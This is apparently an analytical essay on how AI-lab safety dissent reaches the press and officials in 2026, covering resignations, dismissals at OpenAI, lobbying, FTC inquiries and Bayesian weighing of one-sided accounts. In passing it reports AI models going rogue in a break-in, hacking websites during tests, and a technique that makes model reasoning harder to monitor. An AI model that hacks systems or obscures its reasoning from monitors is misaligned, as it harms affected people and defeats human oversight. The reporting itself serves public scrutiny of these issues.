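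Many executives signed the petition, so it was not a revolt against management. OpenAI even agreed, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that the world might one day need to control the pace of AI development.

Coxon and Amodei disagreed mainly about the remedy. Coxon wrote that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and he objected to private companies making such decisions alone. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo suspects that Amodei agreed with Coxon to keep the decision in Anthropic's hands. Amodei's signature in July suggests that his agreement was also sincere. But agreeing was convenient, because it moved the argument from whether Anthropic was behaving responsibly to how fast the whole industry should go.

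#### Why so many people saw it

Coxon's thread had many times the audience of Leike's very similar one from May 2024. Lichtenberg reports that a warning by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew only about a million views. Lichtenberg also lists several earlier warnings from more senior people, including Hinton's departure from Google in 2023. So neither seniority nor the message itself can explain the difference.

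paddo credits the colleagues who confirmed the account. Hubinger's reply did set this resignation apart from earlier ones, but a post has to attract some attention before a senior colleague answers it, so the reply may have been partly a result of the thread's success. A record of how fast the views were rising before and after he replied would help to separate the two, but nobody seems to have published one.

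Another explanation is that the public was already worried. *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes a Fortune colleague who thought the Hugging Face break-in in July had given people a concrete example of AI going rogue when they were also anxious about data centres and jobs. This is plausible, but it is a journalist's impression rather than a measurement of public opinion.

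Coxon had also prepared well, using some of the methods of a press office without having one. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal's exclusive quoting him came out 18 minutes before the thread, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. That looks like an embargo, in which a reporter gets a story early and agrees when to publish it. Coxon gave interviews the same day, though he didn't answer messages from the Associated Press, as MPR News reports.

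Critics questioned how much Coxon could know. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, noted that he had reportedly spent about six weeks at Anthropic, or a few months at most. Most of his three years in the industry had been at OpenAI. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he told Axios he left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up those shares suggests he was sincere. His short stay is a good reason to doubt his description of Anthropic's culture, but a weaker reason to doubt what he wrote about his colleagues' fears, which some of them confirmed.

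### Three dismissals at OpenAI, October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni all worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Wang helped run the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni worked on monitorability. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check it for signs of trouble. He was trying to get several labs to commit to keeping that reasoning readable.

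They had spoken openly about risk in the weeks after Coxon's resignation. On 10 September, Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did, and "very happy" that it allowed him to say so.

#### The company's week

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI confirmed that it had "parted ways" with three people, but did not name them. It said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had broken its trust.

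The story spread quickly. By two that afternoon in New York, CBS News had published *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), whose headline used the company's mild phrase for a dismissal. The News International published *OpenAI takes action against three researchers over sensitive information* (2026) within the hour. That night Fox Business ran Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026), which relied on the Journal's unnamed sources. The researchers hadn't yet given their side, so reporters had little to work with except the company's statement and the Journal's article.

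Most editors used phrases such as "it says" and "accused of" to show that they were reporting an accusation, but this caution could be lost as the story spread. The Straits Times ran a report from the news agency AFP under the headline *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), but its headline for sharing on X left out "says" and the quotation marks, presenting the accusation as fact.

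Journalists also went beyond the company's account. AFP's reporter quoted the three researchers' September posts about AI risk, which suggested to readers that the company's account might be incomplete. The next morning, Abdullahi (2026) raised the possible harm to oversight in the headline *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*.

Nobody has established who told the Journal. The researchers say that they did not.

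#### The letter and the reply

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and answered the accusations one by one. Each also posted a short account on X, where Balesni said that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

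OpenAI replied on X the next morning that a thorough investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

The headlines of 9 October differed noticeably from those of the week before. CBS kept the same reporter on the story but replaced "parts ways" with "firing" in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026). The other two new headlines were *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

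| Headlines | 1 and 2 October | 9 October |
|---|---|---|
| Number compared | 5 | 4 |
| Identify the three as safety staff | 2 | 4 |
| Mention the company's accusation | 5 | 1 |

Nine headlines are a small and unsystematic sample. The letter was the latest news on 9 October, so editors would have led with it regardless of who was right. The evidence didn't fully support the Associated Press headline, because OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with a dispute over AI risks. Still, the comparison suggests that three people without a press office could change how the press described them once they had published a detailed account. Some readers will have seen only the first reports, and first impressions can persist after a correction.

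#### What each side says about each allegation

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations, but it has not said publicly what they were. The public knows about most of the specific allegations only because the researchers described them.

| Allegation | OpenAI's public account | The researchers' account | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
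| Korbak communicated improperly with METR | Did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI gave him this reason, but only verbally; talking to METR was his job | His messages to METR and the rules in force when he sent them |
| Balesni shared sensitive material outside the company | Only the general charge about sensitive information | Senior people knew of his work with other labs; he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details | The material he sent and his managers' replies |
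| Wang read an executive's email | Only the general charge | She had access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | Her request to the IT department and the access logs |
| One of them leaked to the news site The Information | No public accusation | They did not do it and don't know who did | The reporter's source, who will probably stay secret |
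| They shared a memo meant for the board | No public accusation | Nobody at OpenAI raised it with them, and they believe it is a mistake | Records of who opened and forwarded the memo |

The Information's article, published on 1 September, was about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. The three argue that they had no motive to leak this, because the article undermined Balesni's negotiations with other labs. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since someone worried about the technique might have hoped that publicity would stop it.

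The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. Korbak doesn't deny talking to METR, Balesni doesn't deny sending material to outsiders, and Wang doesn't deny opening the email. The dispute is over whether OpenAI had allowed these actions. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", while the researchers wrote that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. A dated copy of the policy on outside communication would help considerably to settle this, and OpenAI could publish it without revealing anything about the three employees.

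Even a clear breach wouldn't show why OpenAI chose dismissal, because a manager can enforce a widely ignored written rule only against employees who cause trouble. Many OpenAI staff signed the July petition or spoke publicly about extinction, and there are no reports that the company dismissed them for it. This is some evidence that speaking out wasn't enough to lose a job, though it may still have made OpenAI less forgiving. How OpenAI treated uncritical colleagues who shared similar material would be better evidence.

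The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. In November OpenAI named METR among its first embedded assessors, so the relationship survived, though perhaps on narrower terms than Korbak was used to.

#### The dismissals of 2024

Wang wrote on X that they were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". The closest precedent is from April 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on the team that Sutskever and Leike led.

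Aschenbrenner gave his account nearly two months later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had shown three outside researchers a document about preparing for advanced AI, after removing anything sensitive. He believed he was really dismissed for sending directors a memo criticising OpenAI's protection against spies. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Izmailov appears never to have given a detailed public account.

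In both years, OpenAI dismissed safety staff for sharing information, and at least one of them replied that he had consulted outside experts in good faith. We would expect this whether the company enforced its confidentiality rules against everyone or mainly against its critics, so the similarity between the two years does little to settle who was right in 2026.

#### David Robinson leaves on his own terms

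David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation two days after the Journal's report on the dismissals and explained his decision in an essay for The Atlantic. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as writing that his former colleagues "try to make good choices" but that OpenAI was failing to take enough care as it moved "from one launch to the next". He wanted AI companies to copy the backup systems and slow planning of nuclear power plants.

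Robinson wrote the first account himself, about OpenAI's conduct rather than his own. A company spokesperson responded on the same subject, saying OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had to defend themselves first. Half of their letter is about who they are and what they did or didn't do, and their safety recommendations come after that. People who resign can usually choose when to speak and what the argument will be about, but in a dismissal the employer can make those choices.

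### The four cases side by side

| | Exit agreements, 2024 | "Right to warn", 2024 | Coxon, 2026 | Three dismissals, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Contracts, letters and emails from OpenAI | None about particular events | None | The researchers' own letter, but no internal records |
| Named speakers | Kokotajlo; many sources were anonymous | Seven of 13 | Coxon | All three |
| Specific claims | The exact terms and deadlines | Few, apart from Kokotajlo's about Bing | Few; mostly what colleagues believed | Detailed answers to each allegation |
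| Corroboration | OpenAI admitted the terms existed | Microsoft confirmed the Bing test | Three Anthropic researchers | None in public |
| Timing | The week Sutskever and Leike left | Two weeks after the exit agreements | Two months after the Hugging Face break-in | A week after the company's first statement |
| Existing public concern | Doubts about OpenAI after the departures | Much the same | High, according to journalists | High, after Coxon and further incidents |
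| What followed | OpenAI dropped the terms | No immediate change of policy | More than 100 million views | New headlines, but OpenAI stood by the dismissals |

Corroboration looks like the most promising explanation. The accused company or its senior staff quickly confirmed both the account that had the greatest results and the one that reached the largest audience. Documents mattered in the first case because they left OpenAI little choice but to confirm the account. Coxon needed no documents because his colleagues could confirm his account themselves. The three dismissed researchers had the most detailed account of their own conduct, but the people who could confirm it still worked at OpenAI and may have been afraid to do so.

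Four cases can't establish this, however. Even if each of the six possible influences in the table could be only strong or weak, there would be 64 combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. Several influences also changed together. Coxon had more support from colleagues than Leike did, but he also had a more anxious public and an article in the Wall Street Journal. The cases weren't independent either. The letter of June 2024 drew on the attention the exit agreements had attracted, and reporters covering the dismissals in October 2026 mentioned Coxon.

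All four cases are also prominent, so they offer no comparison with disputes that attracted little notice. Some of the unknown dissenters may have had documents, named sources and colleagues who agreed with them. If so, those advantages matter less than the table suggests. A researcher could instead list everyone who left a lab's safety team over several years and record who spoke publicly, what evidence they offered and how much coverage they received.

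Even that list would miss people who objected and stayed. It would also misrepresent some who left, because until May 2024 former OpenAI employees who had signed the exit agreement could look content even if they weren't. And it would leave out the arguments that safety staff won. If Larkfield's executives had agreed to a two-month delay, the head of testing would have had no reason to resign, and nobody outside the company would have heard about the dispute.

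## Does the imbalance reach lawmakers and regulators?

Reporters rarely hear from employees who object to a lab's decisions but stay. A regulator or a congressional committee can sometimes require these employees to talk, so officials could know more about a safety dispute than the public does, but in practice they mostly hear what people choose to tell them.

### How officials find out

Officials in the United States learn about disputes inside companies in seven main ways.

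| Route | What the public can see | Power to compel evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Press report | The article, but not its anonymous sources | None |
| Lobbyist's visit | The money spent and the subjects covered, but not what the lobbyist said | None |
| Private briefing | Usually nothing | None |
| Letter from lawmakers | The letter, and the reply if someone publishes it | None |
| Public hearing | The testimony | A committee can subpoena witnesses, but most come voluntarily |
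| Employee's complaint to an agency | Usually nothing | None, but the agency may open an inquiry |
| Subpoena or similar demand | Little, unless a case follows | Strong, because a court can enforce it |

Lobbying and private briefings favour whoever has permanent staff in Washington. A dissenter who never hears what a company told a senator's aide can't correct it. A company likewise can't correct a confidential complaint it doesn't know about, at least until the agency contacts it.

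### What lobbyists give lawmakers

Political scientists used to explain lobbying mainly as exchange, in which groups trade campaign money for votes, or as persuasion, in which lobbyists win over lawmakers by giving them information they lack. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, pointed out that neither theory explains why lobbyists spend most of their time with lawmakers who already agree with them. The donations also seemed too small to buy votes. One careful analysis they cite implied that farm groups had won votes on a 1985 bill with only $180 in extra donations.

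In "Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbying is usually a subsidy to lawmakers. A lawmaker cares about many issues and has too few staff to work on them all. A lobbyist who shares one of her aims offers research, draft amendments and news of how colleagues are likely to vote. This help lets the lawmaker do more of what she already wanted to do, much as a press release helps a busy reporter.

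Suppose a representative's office has 40 staff hours a week and spends four of them on AI. If a lobbyist does ten hours of the office's work and the representative still gives AI a tenth of the total time, AI gains only one hour. But lobbyists usually need the office to work with them, since only a lawmaker can introduce an amendment. Hall and Deardorff therefore compare lobbying to a matching grant. If the lobbyist adds an hour for every hour her staff spend on AI, she might move two more staff hours to it. AI then gets 12 hours of work instead of four, six from her staff and six from the lobbyist, and her other issues lose two.

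The three theories lead to different predictions about who gets access.

| Theory | What the lobbyist offers | Whom an AI company reaches | Whom a dissenter reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Campaign money | Lawmakers willing to trade | Hardly anyone, unless a donor backs her |
| Persuasion | Information that might change a lawmaker's mind | Mostly undecided lawmakers | Undecided lawmakers, if they trust her and she knows something new |
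| Subsidy | Research, drafting and political intelligence | Lawmakers who share its aims | Lawmakers who share hers, for as long as she can keep helping |

Hall and Deardorff expect persuasion mainly before a close public vote, when some lawmakers have no firm view. They also expect sympathetic lawmakers to welcome groups that can offer neither votes nor donations, which would help dissenters. Hall and Miler apply the same idea to lawmakers' oversight of government agencies, which takes a lot of effort for little reward. A safety group could help by giving a lawmaker questions to ask a regulator.

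A company can pay people to draft amendments for a year and a half, but one former researcher can't keep that up alone. Hall and Deardorff concluded that groups with more money would get more of what they wanted even if every lawmaker behaved honestly.

### What the two sides spend

OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. OpenAI's spending had nearly doubled and Anthropic's had nearly tripled, but Google spent more than either, at about $6.5 million. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two labs' combined second-quarter spending of $3.17 million was a record.

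Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the watchdog group POGO, puts the total for OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 61% from a year earlier. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company. These sums cover every subject the companies lobby on, including data centres, so they don't measure lobbying on safety disputes. There appears to be no comparable total for safety groups, although those that employ lobbyists generally have to file the same reports.

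Campaign spending is much larger than lobbying spending. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, New York Post). That is more than 11 times what the company spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. Leading the Future, an opposing group with links to OpenAI, announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025.

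Anthropic's donations pay for much of the campaign to regulate AI labs, which makes it harder to separate company money from safety money. They also contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

Neither side has reliably won the elections it spent money on. Groups with ties to Anthropic put $10 million into an effort to elect Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, to Congress. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who benefited from Leading the Future's attacks on Bores. In November, however, the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, according to the AI news site Transformer. Its article, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), also concluded that AI hadn't decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The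 results are therefore weak evidence about the power of either side's money in elections, and even weaker evidence about lobbying, which continues after elections end.

### Who gets a hearing

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, used the European Commission's published records to count 97 meetings that senior officials held on AI in 2023 (*Byte by byte*, 2023). Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. The records leave out most junior officials and don't show what anyone said, and "industry" includes companies that only use AI. Such counts are rare, and none seems to exist for Congress or for dissenters' meetings with officials anywhere.

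The witness list for a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026 was much more balanced. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), a Bloomberg report, named representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as three former lab researchers: Alex Turner, Daniel Kokotajlo and Coxon, who had confirmed that he would testify.

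Julie Menin, the council's speaker, created this balance. She had invited AI whistleblowers to testify, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come after her office warned that the council could subpoena them. The council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which hadn't responded. Menin was also sponsoring a bill to give whistleblowers a share of the penalties that AI companies pay. The hearing is evidence that a determined official can put dissenters on nearly equal terms with companies, but it doesn't show that officials usually do so.

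### What followed Coxon's warning

Coxon's thread of 8 September quickly drew attention in Congress. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) described a broader reaction than earlier warnings from lab staff had produced, including from lawmakers who rarely join debates about AI. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action within three days. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session.

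Several of the proposals came from people who already favoured regulation. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with bringing together three senators, the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would let regulators demand safety tests and block models that pose catastrophic risks. But Thune had told Reuters in late July, about six weeks before the thread, that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while". The idea therefore didn't come from Coxon, though he may have given the senators a reason to hurry.

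This mostly fits the subsidy theory, because Coxon's warning gave sympathetic lawmakers new material for what they already wanted to do. The unusually broad reaction fits another part of Hall and Deardorff's account. When voters start to care about an issue, a lawmaker's allies work harder, firm opponents become quieter and wavering members may change sides.

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December. When Coxon resigned, the House had only a few working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson had scheduled a narrow bill on data centres. Sanders and Casar introduced their ban later in September, but Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) confirms that it had not passed by November. Such bills usually fail. In one recent Congress, members introduced more than 150 on AI and passed none, according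 to The News International.

Some lawmakers didn't believe Coxon. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI because it could "do that work for me". The lawmaker was describing the staff shortage on which Hall and Deardorff built their theory.

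### Twenty Democrats write to Sam Altman

Casar also led the response to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. They asked what Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI had dismissed them for it. They also wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

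The lawmakers relied heavily on the press. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that they cited a New York Times story about two employees who had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives had replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. On 31 August, OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar without mentioning these warnings. He knew about the omission only because somebody had talked to the Times.

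The letter called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", although the lawmakers were still asking what the researchers had done. It also included OpenAI's explanation for the dismissals. By then there were reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages are a common privacy setting, and using them doesn't prove that the researchers did, but the deleted messages may have been the best evidence for either side.

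OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply. The lawmakers couldn't force it to answer because the majority party controls a committee's subpoenas, and theirs was in the minority. Their party, the Democrats, will gain that power when it takes over both houses in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects hearings and subpoenas. So far the dismissals have drawn attention and questions in Congress but haven't led to a law.

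### When companies join in the warning

Lawmakers heard about the risk of extinction from chief executives as well as from Coxon. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, experts and former government evaluators say Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers such as the military use of AI. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had paused training of its most advanced models.

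James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". A company can want that advantage and also be sincerely afraid, and neither motive makes a proposed rule good or bad.

If the subsidy theory is right, companies should have a greater advantage when Congress writes a bill than when it first notices a problem. Coxon could alarm lawmakers with seven posts, but defining "catastrophic risk" or deciding who counts as an independent auditor takes months of detailed work, and the labs can supply experts for all of it. Researchers could test this by comparing successive drafts of the Senate bill with what companies and safety groups requested.

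A company can also lose support by agreeing with its critics. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter of 5 October in which Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, accused Dario Amodei of an "alarmist approach". Moreno quoted Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Amodei together and asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest in a product that it said might kill them. He had evidently heard the dissenter's case, and it made him more hostile to the warnings. Coxon would probably not have won him over even with greater means of communication.

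### What the Federal Trade Commission can find out

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can demand evidence that neither reporters nor Casar could obtain. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the FTC was investigating the two companies. On 14 October the FTC sent each company a demand, more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Curi links the inquiry to incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites, not to a dissenter's complaint.

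The FTC used civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Under the U.S. Code (2011), it can send one to anyone who may have relevant information before starting a case. Recipients may have to hand over documents, testify and, unlike with a subpoena, answer questions in writing. Anyone who defies a court order to comply risks penalties for contempt (FTC, 2025).

If a reporter asked whether executives at Larkfield, the invented company, had read the memo requesting a delay, the press office could decline to answer. The FTC, however, could demand the memo, every dated version of the safety policy and the logs of all the trials, including any the company never mentioned. Someone at Larkfield would have to swear that the response was complete, so the FTC would know what evidence exists, which most readers don't. It could also question a former tester, since a confidentiality agreement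 generally doesn't excuse anyone from answering.

Skilled publicists are less useful in regulatory investigations. In a guide for companies under investigation, Morse (2017) warns that FTC staff tend to trust documents written in the normal course of business more than what people tell them. Staff are also more likely to accept facts from an executive than from the company's outside lawyers.

The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, notes that Anthropic had already warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received demands but didn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether the FTC was singling Anthropic out.

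The FTC also has limited authority. It investigates unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so if Larkfield had advertised its model as thoroughly tested, the FTC could compare that claim with the logs. But it has no general power to rule that a lawful release was reckless or that a company dismissed a researcher unfairly.

The public may see little of what the FTC collects. Under the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality* section, the FTC generally can't show outsiders documents, written answers or transcripts of testimony without the consent of whoever supplied them. It can give them to congressional committees, and some may become public if it takes a company to court.

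## How should a reader or an official weigh a one-sided account?

Most people will never see the FTC's files, and an official who can demand documents must first decide whether a dispute is worth investigating, so both start from what the parties chose to tell them. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, dismisses its head of testing three weeks after she asks for a delay. Larkfield says she "mishandled confidential information", and ten news sites report this within a day. She says nothing for a week. How likely is it that the dismissal was retaliation?

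### A procedure

The steps below guard against selection neglect, or forgetting about the evidence one hasn't seen.

1. Separate the claims. "Larkfield fired her for warning about its model" contains at least three: that she warned the executives, that the warning was right, and that it was the reason for the dismissal. She could have been wrong about the model and still have suffered retaliation, or right about it and lost her job for something else.

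2. Trace each report to its origin. Phrases such as "the company said" or "first reported by" usually reveal who supplied a fact. If an article cites only "a person familiar with the matter", that person may also be the source of an earlier article.

3. Count repeated reports once. If all ten articles rest on Larkfield's statement, they amount to one piece of evidence. An eleventh adds something if its reporter has read the confidentiality policy or found a colleague who saw what happened.

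4. Ask who was free to speak. The law or a contract may be keeping either side quiet, so silence should count against a party only if it probably has something to show and could safely show it.

5. Ask how likely each statement would be under either explanation. One way is to imagine that the dismissal was retaliation and draft the statement Larkfield would then have issued. If the draft matches the real statement, the real one is nearly worthless as evidence.

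6. Seek evidence that is costly to fake, such as access logs, emails with dates, or sworn testimony. Length alone costs nothing. But if Larkfield said that she had sent test results to a private account on 3 June, it would be taking a risk, because her own records could disprove it.

7. Set a date to revisit the judgement. A good choice is the day when new evidence is due, such as a court filing or an outside evaluator's report. Writing down in advance what would change one's mind makes it harder to explain the evidence away when it comes.

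### The arithmetic of a dismissal

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A 30% chance of retaliation means odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. Let *R* be the statement that the dismissal was retaliation and *D* a new piece of evidence. Then:

$$\frac{P(R \mid D)}{P(\text{not } R \mid D)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(D \mid R)}{P(D \mid \text{not } R)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the dismissal was retaliation divided by its probability if it wasn't. A ratio above one makes retaliation more likely, a ratio below one makes it less likely, and a ratio of one leaves its probability unchanged.

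Suppose a reader starts with a 30% probability that Larkfield retaliated, which is odds of 0.43. She guesses that 90% of companies with a legitimate reason for a dismissal would issue a statement as firm as Larkfield's, and that 63% of companies that had retaliated would do the same. The ratio is 0.63 ÷ 0.90, or 0.7. Multiplying her starting odds by 0.7 gives odds of 0.30, so the statement should lower her estimate a little, to about 23%.

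A second reader has the same information as the first and starts at the same point, but treats the ten articles as ten independent pieces of evidence. He multiplies by 0.7 ten times, which is the same as multiplying by 0.028, and ends up at about 1%.

A week later the head of testing publishes a rebuttal. It gives dates, cites the policy and names the manager who she says approved what she shared. Perhaps half of people in her position would publish such a rebuttal if they had suffered retaliation, but only a fifth would if they had really broken the rules, since the company could expose a false account. The rebuttal therefore favours retaliation by a ratio of 2.5. The first reader's estimate of the probability that she suffered retaliation rises from 23% to about 43%. The second reader gives the rebuttal the same weight, but his estimate rises only from 1% to about 3%. He would need evidence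 with a ratio of about 62 to reach 43%.

All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio of a real company's statement, and the starting figure is a guess about how often such dismissals are retaliation. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Starting chance | Ratio for the statement | Ratio for the rebuttal | Final chance, statement counted once | Final chance, statement counted ten times |
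|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7 | 2.5 | 43% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.7 | 2.5 | 16% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 2.5 | 64% | 7% |
| 30% | 0.9 | 2.5 | 49% | 27% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 35% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 26% | 1% |
| 30% | 0.7 | 5 | 60% | 6% |

Counting copies does less harm when the reader gives the original little weight. At a ratio of 0.9, the mistake lowers the final figure from 49% to 27%, which is still a large error, but the reader can still change their mind. The starting chance also matters a great deal. Two readers who begin at 10% and 50% will finish at 16% and 64% without either making a mistake. They need better evidence, such as the access logs.

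Real articles rarely just copy a statement, so ten of them may deserve somewhat more weight than one statement. The statement and the rebuttal aren't independent either, because she wrote the rebuttal in reply. Strictly, the 2.5 should compare how likely she was to publish the rebuttal under each hypothesis, given that Larkfield had already accused her.

An official can act without being sure, because the certainty needed depends on how much harm or trouble the action would cause. A 43% chance of retaliation would easily justify a letter asking for the logs and a dated copy of the policy, though not a penalty.

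### Testing the dissenter's account

The same steps apply when the dissenter speaks first. Suppose the head of testing had resigned and posted that Larkfield "knew" its model was dangerous, with no details. A reader might think she had an 80% chance of posting this if the charge is true, and a 50% chance if she is sincere but mistaken. The ratio of those chances is 1.6, so if he had thought the charge 30% likely, the post would raise that to about 41%. If he counted ten articles about the post as ten separate pieces of evidence, he would reach 98%.

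Somebody who loses her job will usually be angry whether or not the company treated her fairly, so her anger is weak evidence of unfair treatment. The timing of her first complaint matters more. A memo written before the dispute is much better evidence than the same charge made after it.

When a source knows only part of what happened, readers should ask how she could know each thing she claims. Larkfield's head of testing knows what happened in the 50 trials, but she may not know why the executives released the model, and she may be guessing when she describes the mood in other teams. Readers can believe what she says about the trials and suspend judgement on the rest.

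A dissenter who joins a competitor gains if her old employer looks reckless. But AI researchers have few other places to work, so many would take a job at a rival lab or a safety nonprofit even if everything they said was true. A complaint made before the job offer is therefore more persuasive than one made after it. Readers should still want to know who pays her, just as they would for an expert Larkfield quoted.

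Dramatic warnings also attract attention, which can bring a dissenter interviews, donations or a career as a commentator. The public can get a skewed picture even when nobody exaggerates. If 50 people leave the labs in a year and the most alarmed of them writes the post that spreads, the public hears an extreme view. A reader who wants to know what departing staff think would also have to ask the other 49.

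### Publishing investigations

Readers and officials can't weigh a document that nobody outside the company has seen. When a dispute becomes public, companies often hire a law firm to investigate and then release only its conclusions, as OpenAI did with the WilmerHale review, so readers can't check the reasoning.

Fuller publication is possible. General Motors hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why it had taken more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. His report, made public in 2014, ran to more than 300 pages and traced who had known what and when. Critics objected that General Motors had paid for the report and that it cleared senior executives, but because they could read it, they could also dispute its contents.

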